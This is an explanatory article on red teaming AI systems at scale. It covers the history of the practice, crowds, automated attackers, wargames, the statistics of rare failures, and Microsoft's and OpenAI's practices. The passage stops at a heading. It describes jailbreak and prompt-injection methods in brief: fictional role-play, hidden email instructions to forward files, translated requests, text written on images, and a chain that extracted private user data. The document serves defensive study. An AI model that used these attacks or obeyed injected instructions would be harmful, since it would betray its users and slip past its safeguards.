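# Red teaming AI at scale: crowds, automated attackers and wargames

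## What red teaming at scale means, and how it differs from a small expert team

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before an enemy exploits them or they cause an accident. The attackers are called the red team, and the defenders are called the blue team. Armies use red teaming to test war plans, and companies use it to test their computer networks and sometimes their buildings. AI developers use it to test their models, mainly by writing prompts (the inputs a model responds to) and watching for answers or actions that the model should not produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes red teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse.

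AI red teams were at first small groups of specialists. Red teaming now also includes thousands of volunteers at a conference, competitions with prize money, programs that write attacks automatically, and wargames. "Red teaming at scale" is a loose label for all of these.

### From Prussian map games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming goes back to a Prussian wargame. In 1812 a nobleman, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, presented the king with a battle game in a wooden cabinet, but it was expensive to build and its rules had gaps. Reisswitz's son, an army officer, reworked it for printed maps and added an umpire, who read each side's written orders, moved the pieces and kept unseen troops off the map. In 1824 the king ordered a set for every regiment. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

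During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The idea soon spread beyond battles. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had a red team and a blue team explore which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view, and the CIA created its "Red Cell" after September 11, 2001. These groups were meant to question their colleagues' beliefs, not to break into anything.

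People in computer security took the attacking role more literally. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also trace the practice to hackers whom companies had once threatened with legal action and who later became consultants and employees. By the early 2010s, firms such as Google and Facebook were running bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Security professionals also came to distinguish penetration tests from red-team exercises. A penetration test looks for exploitable holes in an agreed target, usually with the defenders' knowledge. A red-team exercise may come without warning and also tests people and procedures, such as whether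 a help desk will reset a password for a confident caller.

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. Three ways of testing generative AI (systems that produce text or images) became public within seven months of 2022. In February, Google DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another. In April, OpenAI documented the work of outside experts on its image generator DALL·E 2. In August, Anthropic published attacks by crowdworkers, who decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Testing by crowds and automated attackers is therefore about as old as published expert testing of these systems. The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference followed in August 2023. That October, President Biden made AI red teaming part of US policy through an executive order, which his successor revoked in January 2025.

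### The basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a user whose request is refused might rewrite it as dialogue for a character in a novel and then get the answer.

In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is the user of an AI agent, a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending messages or running code. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the user. An assistant that summarises an inbox, for example, might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward private files to a stranger. One practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed attributed such weaknesses to the design of language models, which take in instructions and data through the same channel and so can mistake data for instructions.

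The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an attacking program to pursue 38 harmful goals against GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download. The program reached 15 of them, a rate of 39%. Each goal counted as one attempt, even though the program had four rounds of rewriting to reach it. Counting each round separately would have given a different rate.

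The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, may be a person, a simple program or another model. In the GPT-OSS-20B test, a language model rated the harmfulness of each answer out of 10, and only a 10 counted as success. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, also had a language model score answers out of 10, but counted any score of 6 or more as success.

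A fixed attack set is a list of known attacks that testers run unchanged against every system, such as the same 500 prompts against last month's model and this month's. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. After a refusal in English, it may translate the request into Zulu or spread it over ten harmless-looking questions. An attack transfers when it is found on one model and also works on another, as when a prompt developed on a free model succeeds on a commercial one.

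A wargame is an exercise in which players on opposing sides make decisions under rules and face the consequences. For example, two teams of officers might fight for control of a strait, one of them using AI software to identify ships, while an umpire works out what each side sees and loses. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads participants through a scenario by discussion, often without an active opponent. Hospital managers might talk through what they would do if their diagnostic software started to fail. The difference matters for red teaming because only a thinking opponent looks for moves the organisers did not plan for.

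### Attacking the model and attacking the system around it

A model turns an input into an output. An AI-enabled system combines one or more models that make or shape decisions with people, software, sensors and rules. A bank's chatbot, for instance, includes a model, the bank's instructions to it, filters on its inputs and outputs, a link to customer accounts, and staff who handle complaints. A jailbreak may do no damage if a filter catches the answer, and a model that refuses every forbidden request may still send money to the wrong account because of a line in an invoice. Most red-teaming exercises test the model in isolation, according to CSET (2025), a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University.

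Wicaksono and colleagues attacked the same model on its own and inside a system of agents. They built a sales-analysis assistant from six cooperating agents and recorded 29 points where it called the model. At each point they inserted the 15 prompts that had already beaten the bare model. On average, the prompts succeeded 57% of the time when inserted as a user message and 40% when inserted as tool output. Success rates at individual points ranged from 13% to 87%. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since a prompt that worked once can fail on a second try even against the bare model, but chance does not easily explain so wide a spread between points.

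The researchers also returned to 15 goals that had failed against the bare model, rewrote the attacks with the assistant's full context in view, and achieved some of them. The paper calls these weaknesses "agentic-only", but that interpretation is less certain because the attacking program also had many more chances to succeed. It had five rounds at each of 29 points, compared with four rounds in total against the bare model. The experiment does show that the attack success rate against a model is a poor guide to the rate against a product that contains it, which may be higher or lower.

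### What can grow

The simplest way to scale red teaming is to add people. Fifty testers have more hours and more ideas than five, but many of those ideas will be the same if all fifty are security engineers in their thirties.

A more varied group of testers can improve a test without making it much bigger. In 2024 the AI Democracy Projects asked state and local election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions about voting. An election official immediately spots a wrong registration deadline that a jailbreak specialist would probably miss.

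Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people could type. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks to find out how much the instructions given to a red team affect its results. They used one attacking model, five sets of instructions from real exercises and three kinds of harm, and sent each of 4,500 starting prompts to five target models. They deliberately kept the variety of attacks modest to hold everything except the instructions constant. In other studies, a reader who sees only the total number of attacks can easily assume that they were varied.

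Scale can also mean testing more systems and more scenarios. The same model may be used in a bank's chatbot, a programmer's assistant and a hospital's intake desk, and an attacker can read, access and steal different things in each. Wargames add situations such as an unexpected event, a broken radio link or a commander who trusts the software too much.

Red teaming at scale also means repeating the tests. CSET calls a red-teaming result a snapshot under specific conditions, and those conditions change with every update to the model, its safeguards or the tools around it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also treats red teaming as a cycle, especially when the application's structure changes. Rerunning a fixed set of attacks shows with little effort whether an old vulnerability has returned, but it will not find new ones that the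 update introduced.

### Five methods side by side

| | Small expert team | Public crowd | Prize competition | Automated attacker | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Security specialists and subject experts, on staff or under contract | Volunteers or paid crowdworkers, most without security training | Hobbyists and professionals who choose to enter | A program, often a language model, under instructions that people wrote | A team of players, often officers, officials or analysts |
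| What access they have | Often the deepest: unreleased versions, sometimes without safeguards, and contact with the developers | Usually a chat window | A chat window or a programming interface to targets that the organiser picked | A programming interface; some methods also need the model's internal workings | The real system or a stand-in for it, inside a scenario |
| How long they spend | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours each | Days to weeks, as each entrant chooses | Until the budget of queries runs out or the results stop improving | Hours to days of play, after long preparation |
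| What they produce | Detailed findings, with a view of how serious they are | Many transcripts of uneven quality, and reports of everyday harms | Working attacks, rankings and success rates | Large sets of attacks and success rates that others can rerun | An account of decisions, surprises and failures of procedure |
| What it costs | Expert fees and developers' time | Organising, support and the review of submissions | Prizes, a platform and judging | Computing, plus staff to build the attacker and check its judge | Designers, umpires and the time of senior people |
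| What they tend to miss | Harms outside the members' experience; failures that need very many tries | Attacks that need skill, patience or deep access | Whatever earns no points | Harms that the judge cannot recognise; tricks outside its instructions | Flaws in the software that the scenario never touches; how often a failure would occur |

The columns describe typical cases, and real exercises mix them. The DEF CON transcripts, for example, became material for a bug bounty in 2024. Exercises within each column also vary widely. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Rewards included fixed pay, prize money and appeals to help make AI safe. Some organisers told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others gave them a single risk area and a list of its subdivisions.

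### Why people dispute the definition

Biden's order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. That definition covers nearly any serious test, and people from computer security tend to dislike it. One of them told Singh and colleagues that much of the current work is routine scanning that should happen before any release, and that red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered". Some researchers would rename much of this work penetration testing or stress testing. In the document that accompanied GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked for clearer terms but called all of its testers red teamers for simplicity.

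One disagreement is over whether red teaming requires an attacker. In the 2023 Adversarial Nibbler challenge, participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. An ordinary user could trigger the same failure by accident. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red teaming uses adversarial methods, though CSET notes that some red teamers and researchers disagree. CSET also found people using "red teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do.

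Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming more broadly, as an exercise in critical thinking that should involve lawyers and managers as well as engineers. They want it to begin before anyone builds the system, with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. On this view, a jailbreak contest is a small part of the work. Singh and colleagues are less concerned with the boundaries of red teaming and would let the experimenting continue. Standards bodies are trying to settle at least the vocabulary. In April 2025 ISO/IEC, the joint system for international technical standards, registered a project for a specification on AI red teaming that covers definitions and methods.

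Using the term "red teaming" broadly does little harm when counting vulnerabilities, as long as each exercise reports who attacked what, for how long, and what counted as success. Often that information is missing or differs between exercises, and then the counts are misleading.

Success rates can mislead when attack methods get different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The lower-scoring method had one answer per harmful request, from the final version of its attack. The higher-scoring method had 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising. If a request succeeds once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The extra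 tries alone could therefore explain much of the difference in scores.

A judge can also distort comparisons between systems, even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On system A, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are then 46% for A and 60% for B, so B looks considerably worse even though the two are equally vulnerable.

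The requests themselves may also be a poor test, because a high success rate on a list that includes harmless and borderline requests is not evidence of danger. In one widely used collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about tips for adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

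The instructions also matter, though less. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm explicitly and 18.7% when they did not. Both comparisons rest on only five original sets of instructions, so other differences among the five may account for some of the effect. The evidence on the choice of harm is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. Changing the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Two red teams that test the same model for different harms can therefore get results that differ nearly as much as if they had tested different models.

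A red-teaming exercise can prove that a weakness exists, as CSET points out, but cannot guarantee that there are no others. Good documentation and more effort do not remove this limit. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system had on the day of its release, although users, criminals and outside researchers later uncover some of them. A count of findings therefore doesn't show what share of the vulnerabilities people found before release. The question for an expert's report, a crowd's transcripts, a competition's winning entries, an automated attacker's success rate or the record of a wargame is how much each can show about that share and about the kinds of vulnerabilities people missed.

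## Theory: what more attempts can and cannot reveal

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5%, a tester who stops after 20 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing the attack succeed. The chance rises to about 50% with 138 attempts and about 90% with 460, which an attacker could run overnight with a script.

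### Why an average success rate misleads

Red teams usually test many scenarios, such as getting a bank's chatbot to reveal a stranger's balance or approve a false refund. If a system has 100 scenarios and attempts succeed 0.5% of the time in each, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts per scenario will succeed in about 99 of them. If attempts instead succeed 1% of the time in 50 scenarios and never in the other 50, the average is still 0.5%, but the same attacker will succeed in only 50. Putting the average into the formula predicts success in about 99 scenarios in both cases.

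Testers can avoid this mistake by estimating a separate rate for each scenario, but then they tend to underestimate the chance of success instead. If the true success rate in a scenario is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. A tester who sees only failures estimates a rate of zero and predicts that 1,000 attempts will all fail too, when the chance of at least one success is 99%.

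Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how large this second error can be. They ran three automated attackers against two models, using 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Estimating each request separately gave an average error of 12 percentage points. Their own method estimates how success rates are spread across all the requests, including rates too low to show up in 100 attempts, and its average error was 1.7 points.

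The method assumes the success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have resisted N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is fitted to the data. For example, if 40% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will resist 1,000 attempts and 6% will resist 10,000. When many requests have success rates close to zero, α is small and extra attempts help the attacker less.

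Because α differs between attacks, the attack that succeeds more often on one attempt may fall behind over a thousand, so defenders who look only at single-attempt rates may worry about the wrong one. One of the attackers changed letters and capitals at random. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded less often on a single attempt than a model trained to write attack strings, but it was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

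Feng and colleagues point out that the fitted numbers apply to one combination of requests, attacker, target and judge, and may change if any of them changes. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, so an adaptive attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed much sooner than it predicts.

### What a clean test rules out

When all n attempts fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The same rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and described it as valid for n above 30.

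After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, which is as many uses as the system gets in three days. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is why failures nobody saw in development are likely to appear after release.

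The rule also depends on counting n correctly. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' own documents. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 tries depending on the difficulty. If a developer runs 100 tasks 30 times each and every run fails, the limit for all such tasks is 3%, because n should be the 100 tasks and not the 3,000 runs. If 3% of all such tasks are easy and the rest impossible, a sample of 100 will miss every easy one about 5% of the time, however often the developer repeats each task. Counting the runs as 3,000 separate tests would wrongly put the limit at 0.1%. If the developer publishes "0%" without the number of tests, readers can't calculate a limit.

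In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result, one with no harmful answers, should shift the odds from a given rate of harm towards half that rate. Shifting the odds tenfold from 1% towards 0.5% takes 458 clean prompts. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, only multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts do not halve its odds. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

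A good attacker can provide stronger evidence with far fewer tests. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence when it fails, even though its success rate against unsafe systems is just as high. These rates are invented. To measure its actual rates, a red team would need to practise on systems it already knew to be safe or unsafe.

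### When attackers do not resemble the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the system will face in use. But attackers choose their inputs, share the ones that work and use them again. Ordinary users might not stumble on a particular jailbreak in a billion conversations, but once someone posts it on a forum, hundreds of people may use it the same day. However many tests with ordinary requests the system passes, they can't put an upper bound on how often it will fail under such attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss bugs too, particularly when their access or resources are limited.

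A partial remedy is to state the assumed share of attackers explicitly. Suppose that attackers send one message in 1,000, that 5% of their messages succeed, and that nobody else triggers a failure. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 20,000, or 500 failures in ten million messages. If a newly published jailbreak attracts ten times as many attackers with the same success rate, there will be 5,000 failures, even though the model hasn't changed.

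*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the jailbreak rate for a population with a stated share of attackers. Plain random sampling would require about ten million samples to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%. The paper instead adapts a method that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. The method keeps the tenth of the samples closest to failure, generates new samples near them, and repeats the process. Five such steps lead from everyday inputs to one-in-100,000 events, using roughly 100,000 samples in all.

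In the jailbreak experiment, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average when attackers made up at least 0.1% of the population. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the estimates are less precise than the 2.6% suggests. The method also needs labelled examples of failures to judge which samples are "close", so it can measure a known kind of failure more efficiently but can't help with a kind that nobody has thought to label.

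Most red teams search for inputs that cause a failure rather than sampling at random, and finding one does not show how often the failure occurs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes. Random sampling gives an estimate of the frequency, but the estimate is too coarse when failures are very rare. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this also limits OpenAI's deployment simulation, which runs models on prompts resembling real use.

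### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has seen

So far p has been the rate of a failure that the testers know how to recognise. They also want to know about kinds of failure they have never seen. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next find will be of a new kind in 1953, and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of finds so far whose kind has turned up exactly once. If a red team has 200 finds and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 30/200, so the chance is about 15%.

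A find removed at random from the 200 has a 30 in 200 chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have revealed a new kind had it come last. The estimate gives the probability that the next find will reveal a new kind, but not how many kinds remain. There could be three fairly common ones left or three thousand very rare ones.

To estimate how often users will meet an unknown kind of failure, testers also have to count the sessions without failures. If 10,000 test sessions produce 30 kinds of failure that occur once each, about 0.3% of future sessions will show a kind that the testers never saw. At ten million sessions a day, that is 30,000 sessions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points for 10,000 samples, which is far larger than the estimate. That margin holds for any distribution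 of kinds, and the actual error will often be smaller.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the estimate as a cautious upper limit to decide when to release software after a beta test. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1%, slightly above the average true chance of meeting an unseen defect, which was 7.7%. But the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 57% of simulations, so a developer who relied on it as a limit would often have been too optimistic.

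The result also depends on what counts as a "kind". The estimate stays near 100% if testers count every rewording of a jailbreak separately, because almost every find is then unique, but it soon falls towards zero if they put all role-playing tricks into one category. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the estimate for a purpose unrelated to red teaming, reports that the supply of new kinds appeared unlimited when the grouping was fine enough. Bug reports can also distort the estimate if a company pays only for the first report of each flaw, because people then have little reason to send in repeats and common flaws look as if they occurred once.

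*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Developers normally check their results as they go. If they stop the first time the estimate looks good, they will tend to stop on a lucky streak, and an ordinary 95% limit no longer holds. The paper gives a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks.

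The method works like a bet. Suppose a sceptic claims that at least 1% of sessions would still reveal a new kind of failure. In a simple version, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets against this claim. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and each session with one leaves a hundredth of it. If the sceptic is right, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the developer can reject the sceptic's claim with 95% confidence. That takes 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, almost exactly what the 3/n rule would require. The full method spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times, because the chance of finding a new kind of failure falls as the testers learn.

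Developers can choose what counts as a new failure, for instance only one that their existing safeguards would not have stopped. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than the Good–Turing estimate did. It still requires test sessions that are representative of real use or differ from it in a known way, and nobody knows in advance how future attackers will differ from the red team.

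### Comparing the finds of two teams

Capture–recapture estimates the number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software researchers have applied it to faults found by independent inspectors. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is 24/0.4 = 60. Together the teams have found 42, so 18 would remain undiscovered.

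The calculation assumes that a team is no more likely to find the flaws on the other team's list than the flaws missing from it. In practice, some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each team finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. Each team will find about 30, and about 13 will be on both lists. The estimate is then 30 × 30/13, or about 69, instead of 100. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws, so each team looks more thorough than it is. In the extreme case, adding 40 flaws that neither team could find to the first example would leave both lists unchanged, so the estimate would still be 60 when the true number was 100.

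When teams have different skills, the formula can instead overestimate the total. Security engineers and election officials, for example, may find almost none of the same flaws because they look for different things. Counting flaws also gives each one equal weight, although, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas observe, ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

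### The rising cost of the next bug

Evidence on how quickly a large search runs out of new finds comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs until something crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time. For 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, they calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. But each additional new bug required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it.

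This happens because a few bugs are common and many are rare. Suppose one bug shows up in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, the next in 1 of 2,000, the next in 1 of 4,000, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the fuzzer finds roughly one more bug. After a million inputs it has found about ten, and finding the next one takes about another million. The pattern would not hold if all the bugs were equally rare, because the fuzzer would then find them at about the same time.

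Böhme and Falk estimated results for hundreds of machines by rescaling the times in their records, rather than running that many. They assumed that every machine instantly shared what it learned. In a small trial, 32 advanced fuzzers that did not share their discoveries gained little more from working in parallel than 32 crude ones. Real searches would therefore need more machines than the calculations suggest.

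These results are partly good news for defenders. If a company has searched thoroughly, an attacker with the same tool and a similar budget will find little that is new. But security researchers who responded to the findings said that a better fuzzer, such as one that knows the grammar of a file format, can make a rare bug common. A slowdown also doesn't prove that a search is nearly complete. In a three-month run on a program called libxml2, the fuzzer's progress into new parts of the code slowed, then sped up again. The discovery curves of prize competitions help show whether attacks on AI models follow the same pattern.

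### Forecasting deployment from a small test

A developer who has 1,000 test prompts may want to know what will happen with 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from prompts that failed to produce a forbidden answer. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce such an answer, rather than recording only whether it did. For a specific answer, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, so they could measure tiny chances without running the prompt millions of times.

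The researchers then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. A prompt that works one time in ten is a serious problem, even though no prompt in the test of 1,000 worked more than once in 10,000. In practice, the researchers fit a straight line, on a suitable scale, to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

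To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested them on four Anthropic models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were that accurate 72% of the time across all test sizes. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is too rough to certify that a system will stay below a fixed limit, but it is more useful than treating a clean test as proof of zero risk.

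Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, though it could give the same information in many other wordings. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. Because each forecast is fitted to only ten values, one or two unusual test prompts can shift it considerably. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, using the highest elicitation probabilities seen so far as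 a warning. This would catch some changes in how people use a model, but only for behaviours the developer has chosen to measure.

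## What small expert teams report

A few specialists who spend weeks trying to break a system can show exactly how an attack works and what damage it could do. Their reports are much less informative about how often the attack would succeed and what the specialists missed. Microsoft's AI red team has published one of the fullest accounts of such work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations that the team had completed by October 2024.

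### One engagement, step by step

In one of Microsoft's cases, an application used generative AI to process videos, and the weakness was in ordinary software around the AI.

The red team and the system's owner normally start an engagement by agreeing on rules. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules settle which parts the team may attack, what it must not do, what legal protection it has and how it will report what it finds. The team also needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose. Microsoft's team starts with the possible damage and works backwards to the ways of causing it. For the video application, the imagined attacker was a malicious user who could upload files.

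In the next step, reconnaissance, the team scanned the services the application relied on and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to contact internal machines the outsider cannot reach directly. The team built a malicious video file, uploaded it and watched the replies for details of the internal network. An attacker could have used these steps to gain privileges that ordinary users do not have.

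Each of Microsoft's write-ups identifies the system, the attacker, the steps needed to reproduce the attack, the weakness and the impact, and matches the techniques to public catalogues where possible. The red team reports problems and the product team fixes them. In the FFmpeg case, the product team updated the program and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, so another flaw in it would do less harm.

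Finally, the red team should repeat the attack on the repaired system. Microsoft does not describe a retest of the video application, although it put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Retesting a video flaw can be as simple as uploading the same file again, but a jailbreak needs many more tries because a model's answers vary. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to check that a fix has not created a new problem, and they argue that red teaming without this follow-up is only for show.

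Another Microsoft operation did use the AI. The team first wrote prompts in a language with little online text, which got the system to reveal the names of its internal functions. It then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this attack, because a model by itself has no internal functions to call or user data to steal.

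### Microsoft's lessons

The first of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is to find out what a system can do and where people will use it. The same model can help write a story or summarise patients' records, and mistakes in the summaries are far more dangerous. A model's abilities determine which attacks are worth trying. For example, a small model that cannot decode a message will not follow instructions hidden in it. Larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

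Simple attacks often worked at least as well as sophisticated ones. Many academic attacks use a model's internal workings to calculate which characters to add to a prompt. Microsoft's team instead wrote instructions on a picture, and this got a model that reads images to assist with illegal activities. The model usually refused the same kind of request when the team typed it.

Microsoft draws this lesson from experience and does not report a controlled comparison. Readers cannot tell how many attacks of each kind the team tried or how long each took. A team that tries simple tricks first will also tend to succeed with them first, and may then have little reason to continue.

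Some of the failures involved no attacker. The team asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and counted the men and women by hand. In other tests, team members played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when someone has worked to obtain it.

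Standard safety tests are useful for comparing models, but they measure harms that somebody has already identified. Microsoft's team also looks for new ones. For example, it connected a jailbroken model to speech software to build a system that could try to scam a victim out loud. The team uses its own automated tool, PyRIT, to try more attacks, but still relies on people to decide which harms matter.

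The final lesson is that the work will never be complete. Microsoft's team aims to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them, because it does not expect to make any system unbreakable.

### How developers recruit outside specialists

Developers also invite people from outside the company to test models before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI staff first decide which risks they understand least, then look for individuals, academic groups or specialist firms who know about them. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, they included misinformation and bias.

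The developer must also choose which version to test. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what someone might obtain by getting past them, but the findings may be out of date by the time of release. The finished product has all its protections, including account monitoring, but the public is already using it. OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when looking for new risks and more specific ones when checking a known risk. Testers usually record their prompts, the model's answers, and how serious they think the problem is and why.

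OpenAI then decides whether the behaviour breaks an existing rule or calls for a new one. During tests, GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built safeguards against this and tests to detect it. Testers of an earlier DALL·E system found they could get around a ban on sexual images by describing things that looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

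Developers can also turn a few experts' findings into a much larger test. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its testers, had GPT-4 write variations and used these to check whether the system refused or rewrote unsafe requests. Staff can easily rerun such a test on every new version, but like any fixed set of attacks, it may miss new kinds of failure.

### What a biologist can see
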